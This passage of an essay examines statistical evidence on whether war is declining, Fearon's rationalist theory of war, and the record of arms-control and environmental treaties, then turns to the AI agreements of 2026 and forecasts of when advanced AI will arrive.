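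Clauset studied only wars between states, using the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 of them from 1823 to 2003. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the date of each war and repeatedly drew its size at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

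A simpler test suggests that large wars have become rarer. If they had kept beginning at the earlier rate, we would expect about ten between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 5 per cent. But people divide the record in the 1940s because two world wars had just begun, and almost any period looks calm after such a violent one. Clauset avoids this bias by checking whether a similar lull appears anywhere in a simulated history, though his test could easily miss a moderate decline in the rate of large wars.

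Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. It would have taken only a few decades less if no large war had begun after 2003, but the war in Ukraine has ruled that out.

### How often wars start and how large they grow

In *Only the dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller treated how often states start conflicts and how deadly those conflicts become as separate questions. A simple count of conflicts is misleading because new countries create new opportunities to fight. Twenty countries can form 190 pairs, but 190 countries can form almost 18,000. Braumoeller therefore divided the number of times states began using force by the number of opportunities, as he explained in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He then looked for dates when this rate changed by more than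 chance could explain.

He found no long-term decline, though the rate fell at the end of the Cold War. It had also changed in the early 1850s, around the time the Concert of Europe broke down. The Concert was an arrangement through which the great powers managed their disputes after the Napoleonic Wars.

Pinker told National Geographic that Braumoeller's count mixed "trivial shots across the bow" with serious wars. The American missile strike on Sudan in 1998, for example, was much less likely to escalate than the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This is a fair objection, since a steady number of minor clashes could hide a fall in major wars. But Braumoeller also found no decline in how deadly wars were once they began. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 per cent chance of becoming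 as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. He also estimated that if the world keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill over 1 per cent of humanity in battle.

Spagat finds this part of the book unconvincing. Braumoeller compared how steeply the number of wars falls as their size increases, before and after the Second World War, and could not show that the slope had changed. But the slope would have stayed the same even if every war after 1945 had been half as deadly as before. Spagat also objects that Braumoeller applied the pattern to wars a hundred or a thousand times larger than any in the data. The 13 per cent figure is therefore at best a rough indication of the danger.

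Clauset and colleagues found that most of the largest wars became so large by escalating, rather than by starting with unusually intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each additional year of a war, there is about a 10 per cent risk that the yearly death toll will roughly double and a 1 per cent risk that it will rise at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tend to become less intense, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states. They suggest that governments can keep escalating by raising taxes, conscripting soldiers and bringing in allies. However, the evidence on wars between states is thin. Only 18 of those in their yearly data lasted more than a year, so the researchers had to adapt a model based on civil wars.

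Braumoeller found some grounds for hope in international orders, which are groups of states that share rules and expectations. The Western order after 1945 helped keep peace among its members in Europe and North America. But orders also make war between rival blocs more likely, and none has lasted indefinitely. Institutions may therefore reduce war within a group of countries without reducing it worldwide.

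### Evidence of a change around 1950

Some statisticians have found a decline in the same data Clauset used. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of war sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. They concluded that wars had probably become less deadly, and that 1950 was the most likely date of the change. The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis put it at 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found several changes, including some around the world wars and another near the end of the Cold War.

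Spagat and colleagues argue that the Correlates of War dataset makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that period, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars in China. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. They compared the number of wars after 1950 with the number expected if the earlier rate had continued.

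| Wars included | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 | Chance of so few if the rate had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 49 | Under 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 killed in action | 40 | 28 | About 3% |

This is strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent. The evidence is weaker for larger wars. For wars with more than about 8,000 deaths, the fall could be due to chance, unless the deaths are adjusted for population. Large wars may still have become less frequent, because Spagat and colleagues calculate that their test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in the frequency of wars of above-median size.

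Project Mars also includes civil wars and colonial conquests, so the decline is not only in wars between states. Some of the decline may have happened because European empires had little territory left to conquer, rather than because governments had become more peaceful.

Spagat and colleagues also offer a historical reason for a change around 1950, when the Korean War began. North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then American-led forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts failed with enormous losses, and the war came close to going nuclear. The researchers argue that the great powers learned from this to keep their wars limited and to avoid challenging each other's core territory. If so, governments learned from a disaster they survived, much as the Enga did.

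### The latest figures

In 2020 Reiter observed that the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states except, arguably, for the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. He suggested that the decline in war that Pinker described might just have come late. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a leading source of data on armed conflict, recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025 (*UCDP*, 2026). That is up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. The eight include those between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. In total, 65 conflicts involved at least one state, including those within countries, which is also a record. Thirteen of these each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most conflicts of that size since 1992.

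Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Russia's war with Ukraine caused at least 94,700 of these deaths, about 62 per cent of battle deaths worldwide. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed another 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

These figures are alarming, but neither a few violent years nor a few peaceful decades can prove that the long-term risk of war has changed. The Uppsala program counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths, so its total combines brief clashes with the war in Ukraine. Pinker's objection to Braumoeller's count therefore applies here too. After the invasion of Ukraine, Spagat and colleagues judged that one such war would not overturn their finding of a decline, but that several more very large wars within a decade would weaken it.

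*After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024) argues that wars have disappeared among developed countries but persist among less developed ones. This is encouraging evidence that a group of former enemies can stop fighting one another. It is less reassuring about the United States, Russia and China, which have large nuclear arsenals and do not all belong to the peaceful group.

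### Human nature, institutions and time

A constant rate of war would not prove that the tendency to fight is fixed. Clauset points out that population, trade, weapons and the number of states have changed enormously since 1823, and he cannot explain why the pattern of wars seems so stable. He suggests that peace in Europe may have offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In that case, how often particular countries fight would have changed greatly while the world total stayed steady.

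People's attitudes to war are also a poor guide to what their governments will do. Braumoeller cites another political scientist, John Mueller, who thinks opposition to war peaked between the two world wars. He suggests that this opposition may even have helped Hitler by making other countries complacent.

Even a real decline in war between states would not prove that institutions caused it. Gat, a scholar of national security, calls nuclear weapons a decisive factor in the peace among the great powers since 1945. If he is right, that peace depends heavily on the threat of mass killing, a form of coercive security. That threat could make great wars rarer but the next one much worse. If great wars became half as frequent but ten times as deadly, they would kill five times as many people on average.

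Clauset estimates that researchers will not be able to confirm a lasting decline in large wars until about 2100. If a technology that could cause a global catastrophe arrives within the next few decades, governments will have to decide how far to trust existing institutions before then. They will learn more from studying why particular disputes led to war, when a settlement would have left both sides better off, and why some agreements have held than from statistics on how often wars occur.

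## Why governments fail to agree, and what treaties have achieved

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments could foresee the result, they would do better to agree to it beforehand and save the lives and money. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments so often fail to reach such agreements.

### Why a better deal nearly always exists

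Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in the war. A can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). These add up to only 80, because the war destroys the other 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both. If A takes 60 and B takes 40, each gets 10 more than it could expect from a war.

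Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range, and he proved that it exists under three fairly mild conditions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value. And the two sides must be able to divide whatever they are disputing, or compensate each other for it. This is usually possible. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery. A throne is harder to divide, but Powell (2006) argued that even disputes like this are really about trust, because two rivals could draw lots if each trusted the other to accept the result.

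Motives still matter in this model, because they affect how much a war seems to cost. Suppose A and B hate each other so much that each counts the other's loss of 10 as a gain of 10 for itself. The costs then cancel out, A will accept no less than 60 and B no less than 40, and the range shrinks to a single point. Russell's rival football teams are roughly in this position. The range also narrows if leaders leave the suffering to their soldiers. If the leaders on each side feel only a tenth of the cost, the splits acceptable to both sides give A between 59 and 61. Fearon regards selfish leaders as an important cause of real wars, but he set them aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

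He found two main reasons governments might fail to agree. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or be unable to make promises the other side can believe.

### Bluffing

If A and B each believe they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 80 from a war, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing their forces and plans, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. A government with a clever plan of attack also has a reason to keep it secret, because the plan may fail once the enemy knows about it.

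Talking does little to solve this. Fearon analysed a game in which A makes one final demand without knowing how much B dreads a war. He showed that letting B say anything it liked beforehand would ordinarily change neither the demand nor the risk of war, because even a frightened B would claim to be ready to fight. To be believed, B has to do something a frightened state would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, but doing so may start the war.

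If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that the opponent is stronger than they thought. Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case of this. Leaders do often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, so bluffing about determination may matter more than bluffing about weapons.

### When one side is about to become stronger

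In the original example, both sides know that A would win with a probability of 60 per cent. Suppose A is developing a weapon that will raise its chance to 90 per cent next year, and that nothing can stop it from reopening the deal then. A will then expect 80 from a war, so it will accept no less than 80 in a settlement, and B will get at most 20. B can expect 30 if it fights now, so it attacks.

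Both sides would have preferred to keep a 60–40 split permanently. A would willingly promise this, since a war now gives it only 50. But next year, keeping the promise will mean giving up at least 20, and no court can make A do so. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise not to exploit a future advantage. Neither side has misjudged the other or enjoys violence. The peace terms A could later demand give B enough reason to fight, even if B expects no attack.

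Whether B fights depends on how quickly A's chance of winning rises. In Fearon's fuller model, the territory produces an income every year, so A can try to keep the peace by letting B have most of this year's income. Suppose income is worth 10 per cent less for each year a government waits for it, and a war would cost B a tenth of the territory's total value. If A's chance of winning is about to jump from 60 to 90 per cent and stay there, B will fight, because even all of this year's income cannot make up for its later losses. If the same rise takes six years, at five percentage points a year, the two sides can remain at peace, because B will be only slightly weaker next year and A can compensate it for that out of a single year's income.

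Fast technical change can cause a war between governments that both want peace, and kinder leaders would not necessarily prevent it. This is a better argument for pessimism than any claim about human nature.

Fearon's main historical example is the First World War. German and Austrian leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder anyway and Austria would have had to accept it. This made German leaders readier to risk war, but Fearon does not think it was the only cause, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Similarly, in 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he considered vital to the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him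 to use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union then invaded.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make similar gains, and sometimes did. Modern governments can limit a weapon by treaty and admit inspectors, but this works only if the inspectors would catch cheating before it gave the cheater a decisive advantage.

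### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other.

States face the same problem if attacking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first but only 45 per cent if B does, and a war again costs each side 10. A can expect 65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 45. A safe deal would have to give each side at least that much, or 110 in total, but there is only 100 to share. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first attack may not survive to retaliate.

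Such extreme cases are probably rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking first, Fearon found no sign that they thought this made war inevitable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes war more likely by narrowing the range of safe deals, which leaves less room for mistakes about the other side.

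Weapons that a state buys for its own protection can create this danger. When one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe, political scientists call it a security dilemma. The Enga clans faced this dilemma once their enemies had guns. Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself, since frightened neighbours could still negotiate. It leads to war when the new weapons give an advantage to whoever attacks by surprise, or threaten to change the balance of power too quickly.

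Fearon's theory explains how wars are possible better than it predicts them. Governments can always bluff, and no world court can enforce their promises, so these conditions cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. This fits Richardson's finding that wars seem to begin at random.

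### Groups that share a danger

Averting many dangers requires cooperation among many governments that have no quarrel with one another. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game about climate change that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues used to study this problem in 2008. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost their contributions and had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing the rest of their money.

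A fair share was €20 each. The table compares how much a player would end up with, on average, if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

Selfish players had no reason to reach the target when the risk was 10 per cent but a very strong one at 90 per cent. Contributions rose with the risk, but only about half of the groups at 90 per cent succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of the groups in the experiment narrowly missed the target, which was the worst way to fail because the players had contributed nearly the full amount and still faced the danger.

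Those players at least knew how much they had to contribute. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapses when people don't know where the danger begins. To see why, suppose ten countries will each lose 30 if their combined cuts in pollution are too small, and each unit of cuts costs 1. If everyone knows that they need 150 units and the other nine countries have cut 135, the tenth gains by spending 15 to avoid losing 30.

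Now suppose the number needed could be anything from 101 to 200, with each number equally likely. One more unit has at most a 1 per cent chance of bringing the total up to the number needed. That chance is worth only 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for the unit, so a selfish country will not pay, even though the unit is worth 3 to the ten countries together. The uncertainty makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma again.

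Barrett and Dannenberg's groups behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They nearly always cooperated when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but they failed to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain. In a further experiment, people contributed more when they faced a catastrophe at an uncertain point than when they faced gradual harm, but still not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

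These are small games, and a government that expects to lose its cities may try harder than a player who expects to lose €40. But the pattern is troubling, because people rarely know the exact point at which a new technology becomes catastrophic. It also suggests that locating that point more precisely might help more than persuading governments that passing it would be terrible. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but the other players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

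### Four attempts to control a danger

Governments have tried to control several dangerous technologies by treaty. Four of these attempts differ greatly in how long they took and in what would happen to a country that cheated.

| Agreement | Warning or first proposal | In force | Years taken | How others could detect cheating | What cheating could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1945, the bombing of Hiroshima | Never | – | International inspectors | Punishment that no state could veto |
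| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945, the bombing of Hiroshima | 1970 | 25 | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Sanctions, decided case by case |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968, a British proposal | 1975 | 7 | No inspections | A complaint to the UN Security Council, open to veto |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974, a warning from two chemists | 1989 | 15 | National reports and measurements of the air | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals |

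The Baruch Plan failed because of a commitment problem. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working on its own. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bomb banned first and the controls set up later.

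Whichever country acted first would take a large risk. If the Soviet Union stopped its work and let in inspectors, the Americans might keep their bombs anyway. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first, the Soviet Union might go on building one in secret. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet agreement. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal.

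Under Fearon's model, the United States had a motive to attack while it still had a nuclear monopoly. Bertrand Russell and others urged it at least to threaten war, which Russell hoped would force the Soviet Union to accept international control of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, so a rapid shift in power does not make war inevitable, even when the weaker side is about to acquire nuclear weapons.

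The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more modest. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, though they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much, because bombs are also difficult to make and many countries that could have built them relied on American protection instead.

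Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have also missed serious cheating. They looked mainly at the nuclear material that governments declared, and discovered the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency introduced stronger rules in 1997, but countries can choose whether to accept them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb three years later, and has not disarmed despite sanctions.

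The Biological Weapons Convention came into force much sooner, largely because it required so little of governments. Many military planners doubted that germs were useful weapons, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

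The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. The Soviet government had broken the convention for about seventeen years without facing any real penalty.

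Biological weapons are harder to inspect than nuclear ones, because a factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or anthrax. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The convention is no easier to strengthen now. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that existing international law already provides a basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but predicts that governments will find it hard to agree on any new obligation.

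The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

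The Montreal Protocol discouraged free riding by restricting members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a government that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was emitting a banned CFC again. Others traced much of it to eastern China without needing permission to enter factories there, because the gas had drifted across the border. The emissions soon fell.

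Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem. Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reviews research that calls a problem "benign" when countries want the same thing and "malign" when their interests conflict. Some researchers class ozone as benign for the European Community, which helps explain why its members met their targets quickly. A weapon that could give one country power over its rivals is much closer to malign.

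The four cases show that treaties are not always slow. Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, and most of the fifteen years passed before the main producers had enough reason to agree. Governments can therefore move fast when they clearly see their own interest in a treaty. But the biological weapons agreement, the quickest of the four, was also the easiest to break, so the time it takes to sign a treaty is a poor measure of how long it will take to control the danger.

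### Which treaties work

Famous successes and failures may not be typical, and Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties more generally in a 2022 paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties.

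Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments had intended. They found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Among these, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, where a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

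This agrees with the experiments on fines, in which players could always see who was free riding but contributed far more once they could punish free riders. Detection matters mainly because it makes a penalty possible. Trade treaties seem to work even without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that suddenly raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs.

Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to achieve more than those with hundreds of members, which may be because the countries already agreed or because each felt more accountable. Consensus is also harder to reach in large meetings. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 per cent. With five countries it would be 95 per cent. Negotiators can improve the odds by weakening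 the text until nobody objects, but then the treaty achieves less.

The effects also appeared surprisingly early. They were largest when governments signed a treaty, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaty came into legal force, the last two findings according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman and Poirier infer that publicity and contact between officials during the negotiations may matter more than the law itself. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty gets credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

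The same difficulty affects the bad results. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have more child labour, but a promise to protect children is unlikely to have caused this. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

The research is also narrower than some accounts suggest. Hoffman and colleagues analysed 53 treaties, not the 250,000 reported in *Lessons for COP30*, which is the number of treaties in existence. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, few outsiders remain for comparison, and yearly statistics cannot capture the value of a treaty meant to prevent nuclear war. The lack of a measurable effect is therefore weak evidence that arms control has failed. The evidence that penalties help is more useful because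 it matches both the experiments and the history of the Montreal Protocol.

### The agreements of 2026

Governments and companies reached several agreements on artificial intelligence in the autumn of 2026. None of them requires a government to limit what it builds or to let other countries check.

| Agreement or appeal | Who is involved | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September | Six American companies have set dates for carrying it out | Internal safety teams and outside auditors, by voluntary commitment |
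| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Decision on autonomous weapons, November | Members of a UN weapons convention | Two more years of work on a text, which may or may not become binding |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November | Addressed to all countries | Nothing |

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator, for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines outside human control. On 21 November the members agreed only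 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the talks. The account is detailed but not neutral, since it appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, the supporters first accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, they were discussing a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

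The outcome has some value because governments now have a deadline and a task. But any member can still veto the result, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from strict rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, summarized the pessimist's argument in remarks published by ABC News: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security avoided the problem of consensus by starting with a small group. Its signatories on 9 November included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Such an agreement does little to control a race if the leading competitors can stay outside without losing anything. The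 Paris Call has no penalty comparable to the trade restrictions that members of the Montreal Protocol could impose on outsiders.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves most of the leading American companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors could make broken promises easier to detect, and the deadlines are much sooner than any the diplomats have achieved. But the commitments are voluntary and cover companies in only one country. They give neither China nor the United States a way to check what the other is doing, so the commitment problem between the two governments remains.

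On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework, with independent oversight, for managing the risks of AI within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention took about seven years from the first proposal and had no independent oversight, so a one-year deadline looks very ambitious unless AI can speed up negotiation and verification. Guterres had also asked governments to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but they declined two days before his new appeal. His term ends in December.

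## How much time there is, and whether AI can speed up institutions

Governments may not have much longer than the one year that Guterres proposed for a global framework on AI. How long they have depends on the window, the time left before a technology arrives that could cause or prevent a global catastrophe. Each technology has its own window, and the one for nuclear weapons closed in 1945. The window for a virus that an amateur could make and that would kill most of humanity is probably still open, though nobody knows for how long. Most recent forecasts concern advanced AI, which might be dangerous itself and might also help people invent other dangerous things sooner.

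### Four stages of response

To control a technology, people have to notice the danger, agree on rules, build the means to apply them, and enforce them. The table gives invented durations for an international agreement. These are not especially pessimistic, since the Montreal Protocol took fifteen years.

| Stage | What people have to do | Years in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Recognize the danger and persuade governments that it is real | 2 |
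| Agreeing | Find rules that all the important countries will accept | 3 |
| Building | Pass laws, train inspectors and make their equipment | 4 |
| Enforcing | Catch and punish enough cheats to deter the rest | 1 |

Suppose the whole response takes ten years. If the technology arrives in four years, diplomats will still be negotiating. If it arrives in twenty, the institution will have been working for ten years already, and it would be ready just in time even if every stage took twice as long. The pessimist's second premise, that institutions improve slowly, is true in both cases but rules out reform only in the first.

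A worldwide surveillance system would have to go through the same stages. If governments had four years, they would therefore have to rely mainly on institutions they already have, such as domestic regulators and export controls.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked the panel in April and May when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

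Some people expect powerful AI much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains that he changed his mind over three months that year, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. He reasons that AI research, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems on which a machine can try one idea after another and check the results. He also hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. They disagreed mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, the improved AI speeds up the research further, and the cycle continues for a long time without many more computers.

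| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | If most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will that happen? | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | Median 2047 |
| Erdil | When will full automation arrive? | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | Will an intelligence explosion produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% |
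| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% |
| Patel | When will AI be at least as good as the best human experts in every field? | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

The panel's dates assume that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. If governments begin the ten-year response now and finish at the end of 2036, the panel's figures give them a better than 80 per cent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and Erdil's give them a slightly better than even chance of finishing before full automation. If Patel is right, they will finish several years too late.

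None of these dates is a forecast of the window itself. A dangerous system could arrive well before the panel's AGI, because a laboratory might have an AI that outperforms every virologist long before anyone sells one that outperforms every lawyer. But an AI could also surpass every human expert and still be unable to cause a catastrophe straight away, for example because it lacked access to laboratories or weapons.

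### How good past forecasts were

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
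| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel answered the AGI question months before AI's breakthroughs in mathematics that autumn, so its median forecast of 2050 is probably too late.

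It is harder to say how much too late the forecasts were. The largest errors were about tests whose answers are easy to check, and skill at these may not carry over to every occupation. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The boldest predictions have been too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75 per cent.

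Forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks a group who generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Governments would be unwise to plan around any single date, especially since overestimating the time available is much worse than underestimating it. If they prepare for a four-year window and it turns out to be twenty, they will have wasted some money and effort, but they may not get another chance to prepare if they expect twenty years and have only four.

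### Faster progress at Anthropic

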